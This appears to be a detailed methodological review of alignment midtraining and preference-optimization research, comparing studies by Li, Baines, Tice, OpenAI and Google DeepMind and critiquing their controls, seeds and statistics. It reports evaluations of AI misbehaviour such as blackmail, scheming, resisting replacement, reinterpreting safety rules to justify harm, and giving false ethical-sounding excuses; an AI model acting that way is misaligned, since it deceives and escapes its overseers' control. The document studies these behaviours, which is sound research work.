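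The repeat was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were not public, and it used one seed per arm, compared with Li and colleagues' four. Even so, it is a good reason to doubt that the interaction is a general property of language models. Testing only Llama with the American documents would have shown a large interaction.

### Matching the training budget

Li and colleagues next kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Documents plus fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning alone at every size. On Qwen2.5, the combination matched fine-tuning alone with about 40 times fewer examples. On Qwen3, it needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did.

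On Qwen3, SFT with written reasoning caught up with midtraining when given enough examples. Both arms approached zero misalignment, the lowest possible score, so the experiment cannot show whether the documents still helped. The documents may help only when there is less fine-tuning, or they may give a lasting advantage that only a harder test would reveal. Each point in this sweep also comes from a single seed.

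The savings are measured in fine-tuning examples and exclude the documents. If an example averages 500 tokens, the 41 million tokens of documents are equivalent to about 82,000 more examples, roughly the size of the largest set in the sweep. Whether the documents reduce total training therefore depends on how long the examples are and whether a developer can reuse the documents.

As with Anthropic's documents, a control arm trained on an equal amount of unrelated text would separate the effect of the content from that of extra training. A second control arm, using the same number of tokens for more fine-tuning examples, would show whether documents are the best use of those tokens. The sweep partly addresses this second comparison. The post announcing the study doesn't mention an arm with unrelated text, and it gives no capability scores, so the alignment tax is unknown.

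One of its other experiments did use the same number of tokens of documents and fine-tuning in every arm, so the amount of training cannot explain the differences between them. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that also explained the values behind them, and one as long as the second that added detailed subrules instead. Both longer specs reduced misalignment. On Qwen2.5, cases in which the model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

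Baines and colleagues included the neutral control in a separate experiment, set in a fictional world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some documents described assigning crews by a charter of fairness rules, and others described assigning them to maximise profit. The control arm trained on an equal number of tokens of unrelated text. All arms then went through SFT on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The table shows how often each arm followed the charter when the two conflicted.

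| Base model | Document tokens | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% |

The documents had practically no effect on the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, but a large effect on the others. Testing only the smallest model would have made the method look ineffective. With the same 50 million tokens, the charter documents' advantage over unrelated text was about as large at 12 billion parameters as at 27 billion.

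The control column also shows how noisy the results are. On Gemma 3 27B, the control arm followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time across four amounts of unrelated text, with no steady trend. These runs should have been nearly identical but differed by as much as 17 points, so a gap of 5 or 10 points between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

Baines and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air's MMLU score barely changed after midtraining. The model scored slightly lower on instruction following and refused somewhat more harmless requests.

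### Putting the documents into pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from the fiction and research about dangerous AI in their pretraining text, an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

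In some arms, AI-written documents made up about 1% of the text throughout training. Each document described an AI in a risky situation choosing either the aligned or the misaligned action, and explained why. These arms do not share a base model with the reference, because the documents were added during pretraining. They share its architecture and nearly all its text, but each is a separate pretraining run, done only once because it took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Other arms do share the reference's base model, because they started from its pretrained checkpoint. They added documents either only during midtraining or in a further billion tokens afterwards, half of which came from the documents.

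The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had generated thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions. The table shows how often each arm chose the misaligned action on those 2,671 questions, before and after identical post-training with SFT and DPO.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
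| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Aligned documents helped whenever they were added, but post-training changed how the approaches ranked. Before post-training, adding the documents only during midtraining looked better than adding them throughout training. After post-training, it was 11 points worse. Testing the models only before post-training would therefore have led to the wrong choice of when to add the documents.

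Before post-training, including aligned documents throughout pretraining cut misaligned choices from 39.6% to 5.9% on the 1,503 questions with no matching documents. The gain therefore extends to new scenarios. But compared with the questions that have matching documents, these use the same two-choice format and cover similar subjects, so they are a fairly easy held-out test.

After post-training, the reference model averaged 49% on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 45% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout and 47% for those given them only later. The alignment tax was therefore 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely unchanged, but it fell from 53% to 47% in both arms that added the documents later. Adding misaligned documents after midtraining left the average at 49%, so the extra training alone is a poor explanation for the loss. Chance is still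 a good explanation, because each arm was run only once.

Differences between ordinary public models of similar size can be as large as the effect of the documents. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 17.3% and 15.2% of the time, close to the best arms here, though neither was trained on Tice and colleagues' documents. Llama 2 7B chose it 44.1% of the time.

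### Misaligned documents as a control

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether this result extends to a model the size of o4-mini. One arm trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. Another trained on the same amount of their misaligned documents, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None had safety training, which might have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. Their scores on GPQA and competitive programming did not differ significantly.

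On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the arm trained on aligned documents scored highest, followed by the arm with no documents and then the arm trained on misaligned documents, as expected. All three arms scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The aligned and misaligned arms scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two, the aligned arm did better on a blackmail scenario and the misaligned arm on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On agentic tests, which included scheming scenarios and impossible coding tasks, the three arms' averages did not differ significantly.

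The misaligned arm matters because of what it holds constant.

| Comparison | What differs between the arms |
|---|---|
| Aligned documents and no documents | Extra training, the subject of AI safety, and the behaviour described |
| Aligned documents and misaligned documents | Only the behaviour described |

Psychologists would call the arm trained on documents about badly behaved AIs an active control. Participants in an active control do something similar to the tested activity in time, effort and setting, so those features cannot explain a difference in results. On the chat tests, both document arms scored at least as well as the arm without documents. If OpenAI had trained only the aligned arm and the arm without documents, it could easily have credited the improvements to the good examples. Documents about badly behaved AIs brought similar improvements, so something else was responsible.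 OpenAI suggests that reading about either good or bad behaviour makes alignment more salient to the model. It also raises the possibility that such documents make models better at recognising tests.

The benefit of aligned documents in Tice and colleagues' results also depends on the baseline. After post-training, models given aligned documents throughout pretraining did 21.7 points better than models given neither kind of document, but only 13.7 points better than models given misaligned documents, because the misaligned documents had also helped. When the documents came later, the misaligned ones did harm, so aligned documents look more beneficial when compared with them than when compared with no documents.

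Comparing the aligned arm with the misaligned arm, which is not a neutral baseline, can overstate the benefit of aligned documents. If aligned documents raise a score by 5 points and misaligned ones lower it by 5, the gap is 10 points, but a developer using the aligned set would gain only 5. A fourth arm trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from extra training and how much from the documents' subject. This arm would have been most useful on the chat tests, where both sets of documents seemed to help.

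### Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published an informal account of teaching Gemini 3 Flash a list of positive traits. Its researchers midtrained the model on invented forum threads, emails, blog posts and papers about a Gemini that had the traits. They then used SFT on a mix of the model's ordinary SFT data and single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice and the assistant showed the traits.

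The four safety tests were deliberately different from that training. In the first, a simulated therapy client with escalating delusions tried to get the model to confirm them. The second gave the model strong incentives to hit a target by breaking rules. The third was the agentic misalignment test. In the fourth, an AI auditor spent five turns trying to get the model to violate a particular trait.

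SFT improved results on all four tests, by amounts the researchers call mild to significant. Midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the gains from SFT. Capability, measured by side-by-side comparisons of answers and by a coding benchmark, stayed mostly flat.

Those results came after many weeks of failure. Early midtraining runs severely reduced the models' capabilities, which the researchers think they partly avoided by starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one. The wrong starting point can also make a safety score misleading, because a model that has lost the ability to use its tools can't use them for harm. It may also give a false but ethical-sounding reason for not using them, and an evaluator could mistake its inability for good behaviour.

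Early versions could also list the traits without showing them in conversation, so a quiz about values would have made the training look successful too soon. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. Two versions of GLM-4.5-Air scored about equally well on knowledge and endorsement of the charter, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

The Gemini study did not test midtraining on unrelated or misaligned documents, so its gains could partly reflect extra training or the subject of the documents rather than the good behaviour they describe. The researchers also used the auditing test to improve their method, so the result on that test is somewhat inflated and the other three tests are better evidence.

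### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in nearly everything that could matter.

| Model | Documents | Later training | Tests | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | A spec and its reasons | SFT on conversations that follow the spec | Agents facing replacement | Large on Qwen2.5, small on Qwen3 |
| New 6.9B models | AIs in risky scenarios | General SFT and DPO | Two-choice questions | Large |
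| o4-mini-sized model | The same scenarios | SFT and reinforcement learning, no safety training | Questions, chat and agents | Clear on questions, mostly absent elsewhere |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini showing certain traits | SFT that includes conversations showing the traits | Long chats and agents | Positive on most tests |

The later training looks like the most promising explanation. In the Qwen and Gemini experiments, the fine-tuning demonstrated the behaviour that the documents described, whereas OpenAI's model was then trained on mathematics and coding tasks. If documents work mainly by changing what a model learns from demonstrations, OpenAI's later training lacked the demonstrations they need to have much effect.

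Other experiments support this. After SFT that fully demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other two from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the neutral SFT examples with ones that favoured profit, GLM-4.5-Air's charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. In Li and colleagues' setting, making 2% of the examples contradict the spec raised misalignment on Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% for a model that had not trained on the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a study of documents about compassion on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that their advantage over instruction tuning disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

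Reinforcement learning may weaken the documents' influence more than SFT does. On a version of Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents' lead over the control was 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After SFT, it was 34 points according to the paper's text and 20 according to its results table. The control had trained on 50 million tokens instead of 190 million, so the training budgets were not matched as they were in the other comparisons. Anthropic's gains persisted through reinforcement learning, but in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Li and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested their method against reinforcement learning.

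Both the spec documents and Tice and colleagues' scenario documents gave reasons for the AI's behaviour, so the presence of reasons does not obviously explain the difference in results. Tice and colleagues' documents also included concrete cases, which seem to matter. On Gemma 3 12B, removing worked examples from the charter documents cut charter choices from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. Nobody has isolated the effect of whose behaviour the documents describe. Google DeepMind wrote about Gemini, and Li and colleagues wrote about the model's own spec, while Tice and colleagues wrote about assorted fictional AIs. A model might learn a lot about how such characters act without applying it to itself.

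The base model could also account for much of the disagreement. The two Qwen models responded very differently to the same recipe, and OpenAI tried only one model, which already scored well on the questions. The results conflict less on similar tests. OpenAI's blackmail scenario is the chat test closest to Li and colleagues' evaluation, and it was one of the few on which aligned documents beat misaligned ones, so part of the disagreement may be that OpenAI looked at more kinds of behaviour.

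### An experiment that could decide

A crossed experiment on one base model could separate most of these explanations. It would train the model separately on four sets of text with equal token counts: documents about the model's own spec, the aligned scenarios, the misaligned scenarios, and unrelated text. Each resulting model would then be trained further in three separate ways: reasoning practice alone, SFT on conversations that follow the spec, and that SFT followed by reasoning practice. This makes twelve arms, but the compute-heavy early stage would run only four times per seed.

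The explanations predict different results. If OpenAI found little because its later training contained no demonstrations, the aligned scenarios should beat the misaligned ones on agentic tests once the SFT is added. If the documents needed to be about the model itself, the spec documents should do well in the branches where the scenarios fail. If reinforcement learning erases the effect, the aligned scenarios' lead should appear after the SFT and shrink during the reasoning practice that follows. If all the sets perform alike in every branch, the base model is the most likely cause, and the next step is to repeat a few arms on Qwen2.5-32B, where documents are known to have had a large effect.

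OpenAI could run a smaller version by taking its three models from before reinforcement learning and giving each the same SFT on good behaviour. Adding the SFT to the finished models would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret, because if nothing changed, the reinforcement learning might already have removed what the documents taught. Either version would need several seeds and tests on which the control still misbehaves fairly often.

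## Eight training algorithms at four model sizes

The midtraining results depended heavily on the model, but those studies also differed in their data, later training and tests. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tried to vary only the training algorithm and the model size. Li wrote OXRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same code for loading models, handling data and testing. Li used it for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

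The study trains models on school mathematics and tests their mathematics and general ability, but not their safety. It is therefore evidence about how far to trust comparisons between algorithms, not about which algorithm makes a model safer. It also starts from instruction-tuned checkpoints. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes their post-training as SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, so most arms gave the model more of a kind of training it had already received.

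### How the algorithms differ

The SFT arms learned to imitate the reference solutions that come with GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The preference arms learned from pairs of model-written answers to the same problems. For each pair, DPO minimises the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] )

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected answer does.

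Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), does without the frozen copy:

L = −log σ( (β/n₁) log π(y₁) − (β/n₂) log π(y₂) − γ )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. Dividing by them gives an average per token, so a long answer isn't penalised simply for having more tokens. The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's.

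Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected answers toward a fixed value. Li also tested KTO and three versions of GRPO (SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO).

### The reversal on GSM8K

The table gives the percentage of 1,319 test problems that each arm solved. Li ran 25 of the 32 possible combinations of algorithm and size.

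| Arm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |
| SimPO minus SFT | −7.9 | −15.7 | −11.5 | +9.4 |

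SimPO is far behind SFT at the three smaller sizes but clearly ahead at 7B, so a comparison that stopped at 3B would have favoured SFT at every size. Among five methods, nine of the ten pairs change order between 1.5B and 7B. The exception is IPO and KTO, where IPO stays ahead.

SGRPO did best at 1.5B, but it used about 12 times as much GPU time as SFT, and Li did not run it on the larger models. Training with CISPO made the model much worse, probably because of its settings or a numerical failure more than the idea behind it.

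### Strict and flexible scoring

GSM8K's reference solutions end with four hash signs and the final number. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, documents two common ways to score an answer. Strict scoring accepts only a number written after the hash signs, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the answer. Li's main results use strict scoring, but an appendix gives flexible scores from the original runs for most arms.

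| Arm | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| 1.5B, DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| 1.5B, SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| 3B, starting checkpoint | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 3B starting checkpoint could solve most of the problems but usually wrote its answers in the wrong format. SFT raised its score by about 7 points under strict scoring, but all three methods lowered its score by 19 to 22 points under flexible scoring.

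At 7B, flexible scoring cuts SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to 0.7 and moves SimPO from first place to fourth of five. DPO still overtakes SFT, but gradually, scoring 5.8 points below it at 1.5B, 1.4 below at 3B and 4.7 above at 7B. SimPO also gains steadily on SFT, from 12.5 points below to 3.7 below to 0.7 above. Under flexible scoring, results from the smaller models do partly indicate what happens at 7B.

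Li attributes part of the reversal to format, and takes SimPO's higher strict score at 7B as a sign of exceptionally well-formatted answers. Another explanation is that the model often kept writing after it had finished the problem. An answer can pass strict scoring and fail flexible scoring only if it gives the right number after the hash signs and then writes a different one. At least 4.9% of SimPO's answers must have done this.

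Flexible scoring therefore probably understates SimPO's ability at 7B, just as strict scoring understates SFT's. A fairer rule would use the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise. SimPO would score at least 85.8% under that rule, so it might well still lead SFT, but probably by less than 9.4 points.

### Whether size caused the reversal

Li concludes that scale caused the reversal, but LoRA could also explain it. All the 7B runs used LoRA because full training did not fit on the hardware, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained every weight. To separate the two explanations, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA. The table shows SimPO's score minus SFT's.

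| Size | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | −11.5 | −11.1 |
| 7B | not run | +9.4 |

LoRA alone doesn't produce the reversal, since SimPO was still far behind at 3B. But LoRA could make little difference at 3B and a large one at 7B, and only full training at 7B, the empty cell, would show whether it does. Li acknowledges the gap but thinks this explanation unlikely.

In the original runs for the 3B check, SFT scored 18.04% with both full training and LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.90% with both. Two training methods would rarely solve exactly the same number of problems, let alone twice, so it would be worth confirming that the runs labeled LoRA really used it.

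DPO scores 16.0% at 3B and 83.9% at 7B, a jump Li also attributes to scale. But the starting checkpoints already differ by 65 points, and much of that gap comes from the 3B model's formatting. Qwen's developers report a gap of 5 points, with 86.7% for the 3B checkpoint and 91.6% for the 7B one. The prompts also differed by size, with no worked examples for the 0.5B model and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

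Another possible explanation is the training data. Li describes the loss function as the only thing that varies, but SFT imitated reference solutions while the preference methods learned from model-written answers. A weak model can learn a lot from the reference solutions, but a model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain little from copying them. This would explain why SFT added 23 points at 1.5B and less than one at 7B. Running SFT on the preferred answers from the preference pairs would test this.

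All four models are also from the Qwen 2.5 family, so the reversal may be specific to it. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Mistral and Llama families, and GSM8K scores fell by 5 to 18 points. They trained on general chat data, so their result doesn't contradict Li's, but it shows that size alone doesn't make SimPO good for mathematics.

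### Repeated runs that were identical

The seed usually determines the order in which a model sees its training examples. OXRL did not pass the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, which therefore used its default seed every time. As a result, repeated runs of SFT and the preference methods produced the same model, and a standard deviation of 0.0 in Li's results means that one run was counted several times.

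Li found the bug, reported it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each. The methods' ranking stayed the same, but some scores changed a lot. SimPO originally scored 43.4%, and its three new runs scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%. At 3B, Li reran DPO with two seeds and the other methods with one.

The 7B runs were never repeated with working seeds, so the study's most striking result comes from one run per method. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is well within the variation SimPO showed at 1.5B. Its 9.4-point lead over SFT under strict scoring is harder to attribute to chance.

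Li's results are not good evidence that training becomes less stable as models grow. Li suggests this because DPO's standard deviation was 2.01 points at 3B and 0.61 at 1.5B, but the 3B figure comes from only two runs, and DPO at 1.5B had a standard deviation of 2.27 in another of Li's experiments.

### Differences that disappear on other tests

The choice of algorithm made a large difference on GSM8K and almost none on other tests. The next table compares the trained 1.5B models on GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and the average of three general reasoning tests (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande).

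| Test | Lowest arm (%) | Highest arm (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.67 (SimPO) | 58.00 (SGRPO) | 19.33 |
| MATH | 26.50 (DPO) | 27.04 (SFT) | 0.54 |
| General tests | 59.01 (SimPO) | 59.48 (SGRPO) | 0.47 |

Li describes the ranking as reversed on MATH as well, since SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO falls from first to fourth. With 5,000 problems and an accuracy of about 27%, the standard error of each score is

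√(0.27 × 0.73 / 5,000) ≈ 0.63 points

The whole spread is smaller than that, so the test found no difference between the methods, and their order on MATH means very little.

The comparison might have shown a difference between the arms under better conditions. Qwen's developers report 55.2% on MATH for the 1.5B starting checkpoint, about twice what any of Li's arms scored. If the prompts or the scoring rule kept every arm's score far below its real ability, they could also have hidden differences between the arms.

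The general tests are multiple-choice, so the form of the answer matters less. The starting checkpoint averaged 59.30% on them, and the worst arm lost 0.29 points. At 7B the largest loss was 0.56 points. The alignment tax on these tests was close to zero, if the term applies to mathematics training.

In the safety experiment by Janiak and colleagues, the algorithms differed far more on unfamiliar prompts than on prompts from the training dataset, so algorithms do not always score similarly on unfamiliar tests.

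### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of modifications to DPO, usually with evidence that the new version is better. Li trained the 1.5B model with ordinary DPO and with 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. According to the study's summary, none of the alternatives beat DPO.

Testing 19 alternatives creates many chances for a lucky result. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If all 19 alternatives were really equal to DPO, and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

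1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real differences harder to detect.

| Version | Mean (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
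| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO, DPOP and AlphaPO would each have differed significantly from DPO if Li had tested only that one method against it. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse than DPO.

Failing to find an improvement is informative only if the experiment could have found one. That ability is called statistical power. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across five seeds. If another version varies as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

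2.27 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.44 points

The smallest difference that the experiment would detect 80% of the time is roughly

(3.01 + 0.84) × 1.44 ≈ 5.5 points

where 3.01 is the number of standard errors that the corrected threshold demands and 0.84 is the extra needed for 80% power. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test, which allows for estimating it from five runs, needs a difference of about 7.7 points. Without the correction for multiple tests, the figure would be about 4.6.

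Li states that the design has 80% power to detect differences of 1 point. By the first formula, that would take about 150 runs of each version, but the study used five. An improvement of 3 or 4 points, which most developers would welcome, would usually have gone undetected. ORPO's advantage of 4.1 points has an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9, so ORPO may well be better than DPO on this task.

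The results therefore show that no version had an advantage large enough to stand out in five runs, but they don't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss function is worth only about 1 point. The runs may also not have been fully independent. Li reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended with the same training loss on every seed, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy scores that varied for every version.

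### What fair tuning requires

Li did not tune the algorithms, and says that each version of DPO used its published default settings, as a typical user would. But Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1, the same value as for DPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. DPO multiplies β by a total over the whole answer, and SimPO multiplies it by an average per token, so using the same value for both does not treat them equally.

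SimPO reaches its target when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β. With Li's settings, this is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the preferred answer's tokens must be e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on geometric average. Since no probability can exceed 1, the model can reach the target only by making the rejected answer's tokens extremely improbable. With the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for their four models, the required ratio is between 1.1 and 2.2.

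The rejected answers in Li's data are ordinary model-written attempts at mathematics problems, so pushing the model this hard away from them could easily damage its writing. That might explain why SimPO did so badly on the small models, but not why it did well at 7B. Repeating the smaller runs with a β of 2 would show how much of the reversal comes from SimPO itself rather than from the β setting.

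Other studies also suggest that no single set of hyperparameters suits every method. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned each method separately on each model, and on one model the best learning rates of two methods differed tenfold. There is less agreement on how sensitive SimPO is to its settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's β and γ are hard to set, while *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found SimPO less sensitive than DPO. The 2024 paper recommends a β of 1.0 to 1.5, still at least ten times Li's value.

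Tuning can matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each of eight preference methods over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On a summarisation task with a 3B Llama model, adding and tuning β raised the win rate of one method, ASFT, by 43 points. After tuning, all eight methods were within 6 points of one another.

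Model size still made a difference after this tuning, but it did not reverse the ranking. On general instructions, the eight methods were hard to tell apart at 3B. On an 8B Llama model, the four that compare the two answers directly, including DPO and SimPO, won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while the four that score each answer separately won 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that no method clearly beats a well-tuned DPO, which agrees with Li's practical advice and is based on better evidence.

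The largest tuning effort is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 algorithms on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in more than 3,500 runs. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of 27 combinations per task, from three settings with three values each. For six of the algorithms, the table shows how often a larger model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

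| Algorithm | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler algorithm related to PPO, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers it has written. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but on the second task it did no better than the starting model. Rankings can evidently change with the task even when the model size is fixed and every method gets the same tuning.

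Small gaps between win rates in the table are weak evidence of real differences. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 4. The version of DPO tested here also differs from Li's, because it collected new preferences during training while Li's used stored pairs.

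Spangher and colleagues used one model size, so they could not have found a reversal like Li's. Li could not tell whether a reversal came from the algorithms or from settings that happened to suit one size, because each method was run with only one setting. Separating these two explanations would require tuning every method again at every size.

Fair tuning requires more than an equal number of trials for each method. The range of values tried must also include those that the method's inventors recommend and extend far enough to contain the best value. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so an even lower one might have been better.

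The researchers also have to choose settings on one set of problems and report results on another, using new seeds. Otherwise the method with more trials has more chances to score well by luck. If 27 settings were all equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the best score would be about 4.5 points above the average through luck alone, which is more than ORPO's measured advantage over DPO.

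At the speeds Li reports, trying 27 settings for each of the five methods at 7B would take about 820 GPU-hours, three and a half times what the whole study used. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost only about $2,500.

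## Whether a safety comparison at one size predicts another

Experiments on small models take less compute, so developers would like to use them to choose a safety method for a large model. This works only if the better method stays better as models grow. The ranking changed in Li's mathematics experiments, where SimPO did worse than SFT at sizes up to 3 billion parameters but better at 7 billion. Few researchers have run the same comparison of safety methods at several model sizes, and most who did tested only a narrow range.

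### A simple model of method and size

A rough way to describe the problem is to let each method's effect change steadily with the logarithm of model size:

safety = a(N) + b_m + c_m log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions and m is the method. The term a(N) covers whatever size does to safety regardless of method. The method contributes b_m at 1 billion parameters, and c_m is the change in that contribution with each tenfold increase in size. Subtracting one method's score from another's at the same size gives

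lead of method 1 = (b₁ − b₂) + (c₁ − c₂) log₁₀ N

The term a(N) cancels, so researchers can compare two methods at one size without knowing how size itself affects safety.

Suppose method 1 leads by 6 points at 1B parameters, and its lead shrinks by 4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. At N billion parameters, the lead is then 6 − 4 log₁₀ N points, which reaches zero when log₁₀ N = 1.5, or at about 32B.

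| Model size | 1B | 10B | 32B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of method 1 (points) | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

An experiment at 1B would measure the 6-point lead but could not estimate c₁ − c₂, because log₁₀ 1 is zero. An experiment at any other single size could not estimate it either. A 2-point lead at 10B could stay constant, grow or soon disappear as model size increases.

Extrapolating a line from results at two sizes magnifies their errors. If one method leads by 6 points at 1B and 2 points at 10B, each with a standard error of 2 points, its predicted lead at 100B is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, with a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 points. The size at which the order flips is even less certain. If the lead shrank from its 1B value by 3 points per tenfold increase in size instead of 4, the order would flip at 100B, and if it shrank by 5, at about 16B.

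A straight line also fails if behaviour changes abruptly. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, the fairness charter documents beat unrelated text by 3 points on a 4B Gemma model and by 43 points on a 12B one. Extending a line through those results gives a lead of more than 70 points at 27B, but the measured lead was 36. A straight line also fails near the end of a scale, because the gap between two methods must shrink as both approach zero misbehaviour.

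### Anthropic's early experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Their simplest method was a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an amount that depended little on size. The relation between size and alignment tax therefore varied with the test, even for a single method.

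One study compared prompting with context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to make the predictions it would make with the prompt in front of it. Both methods reduced toxic text by similar amounts in the larger models. When the text to be continued was already toxic, the larger reduction appeared only at about 12B parameters. Testing only the smaller models would have made both methods look weak.

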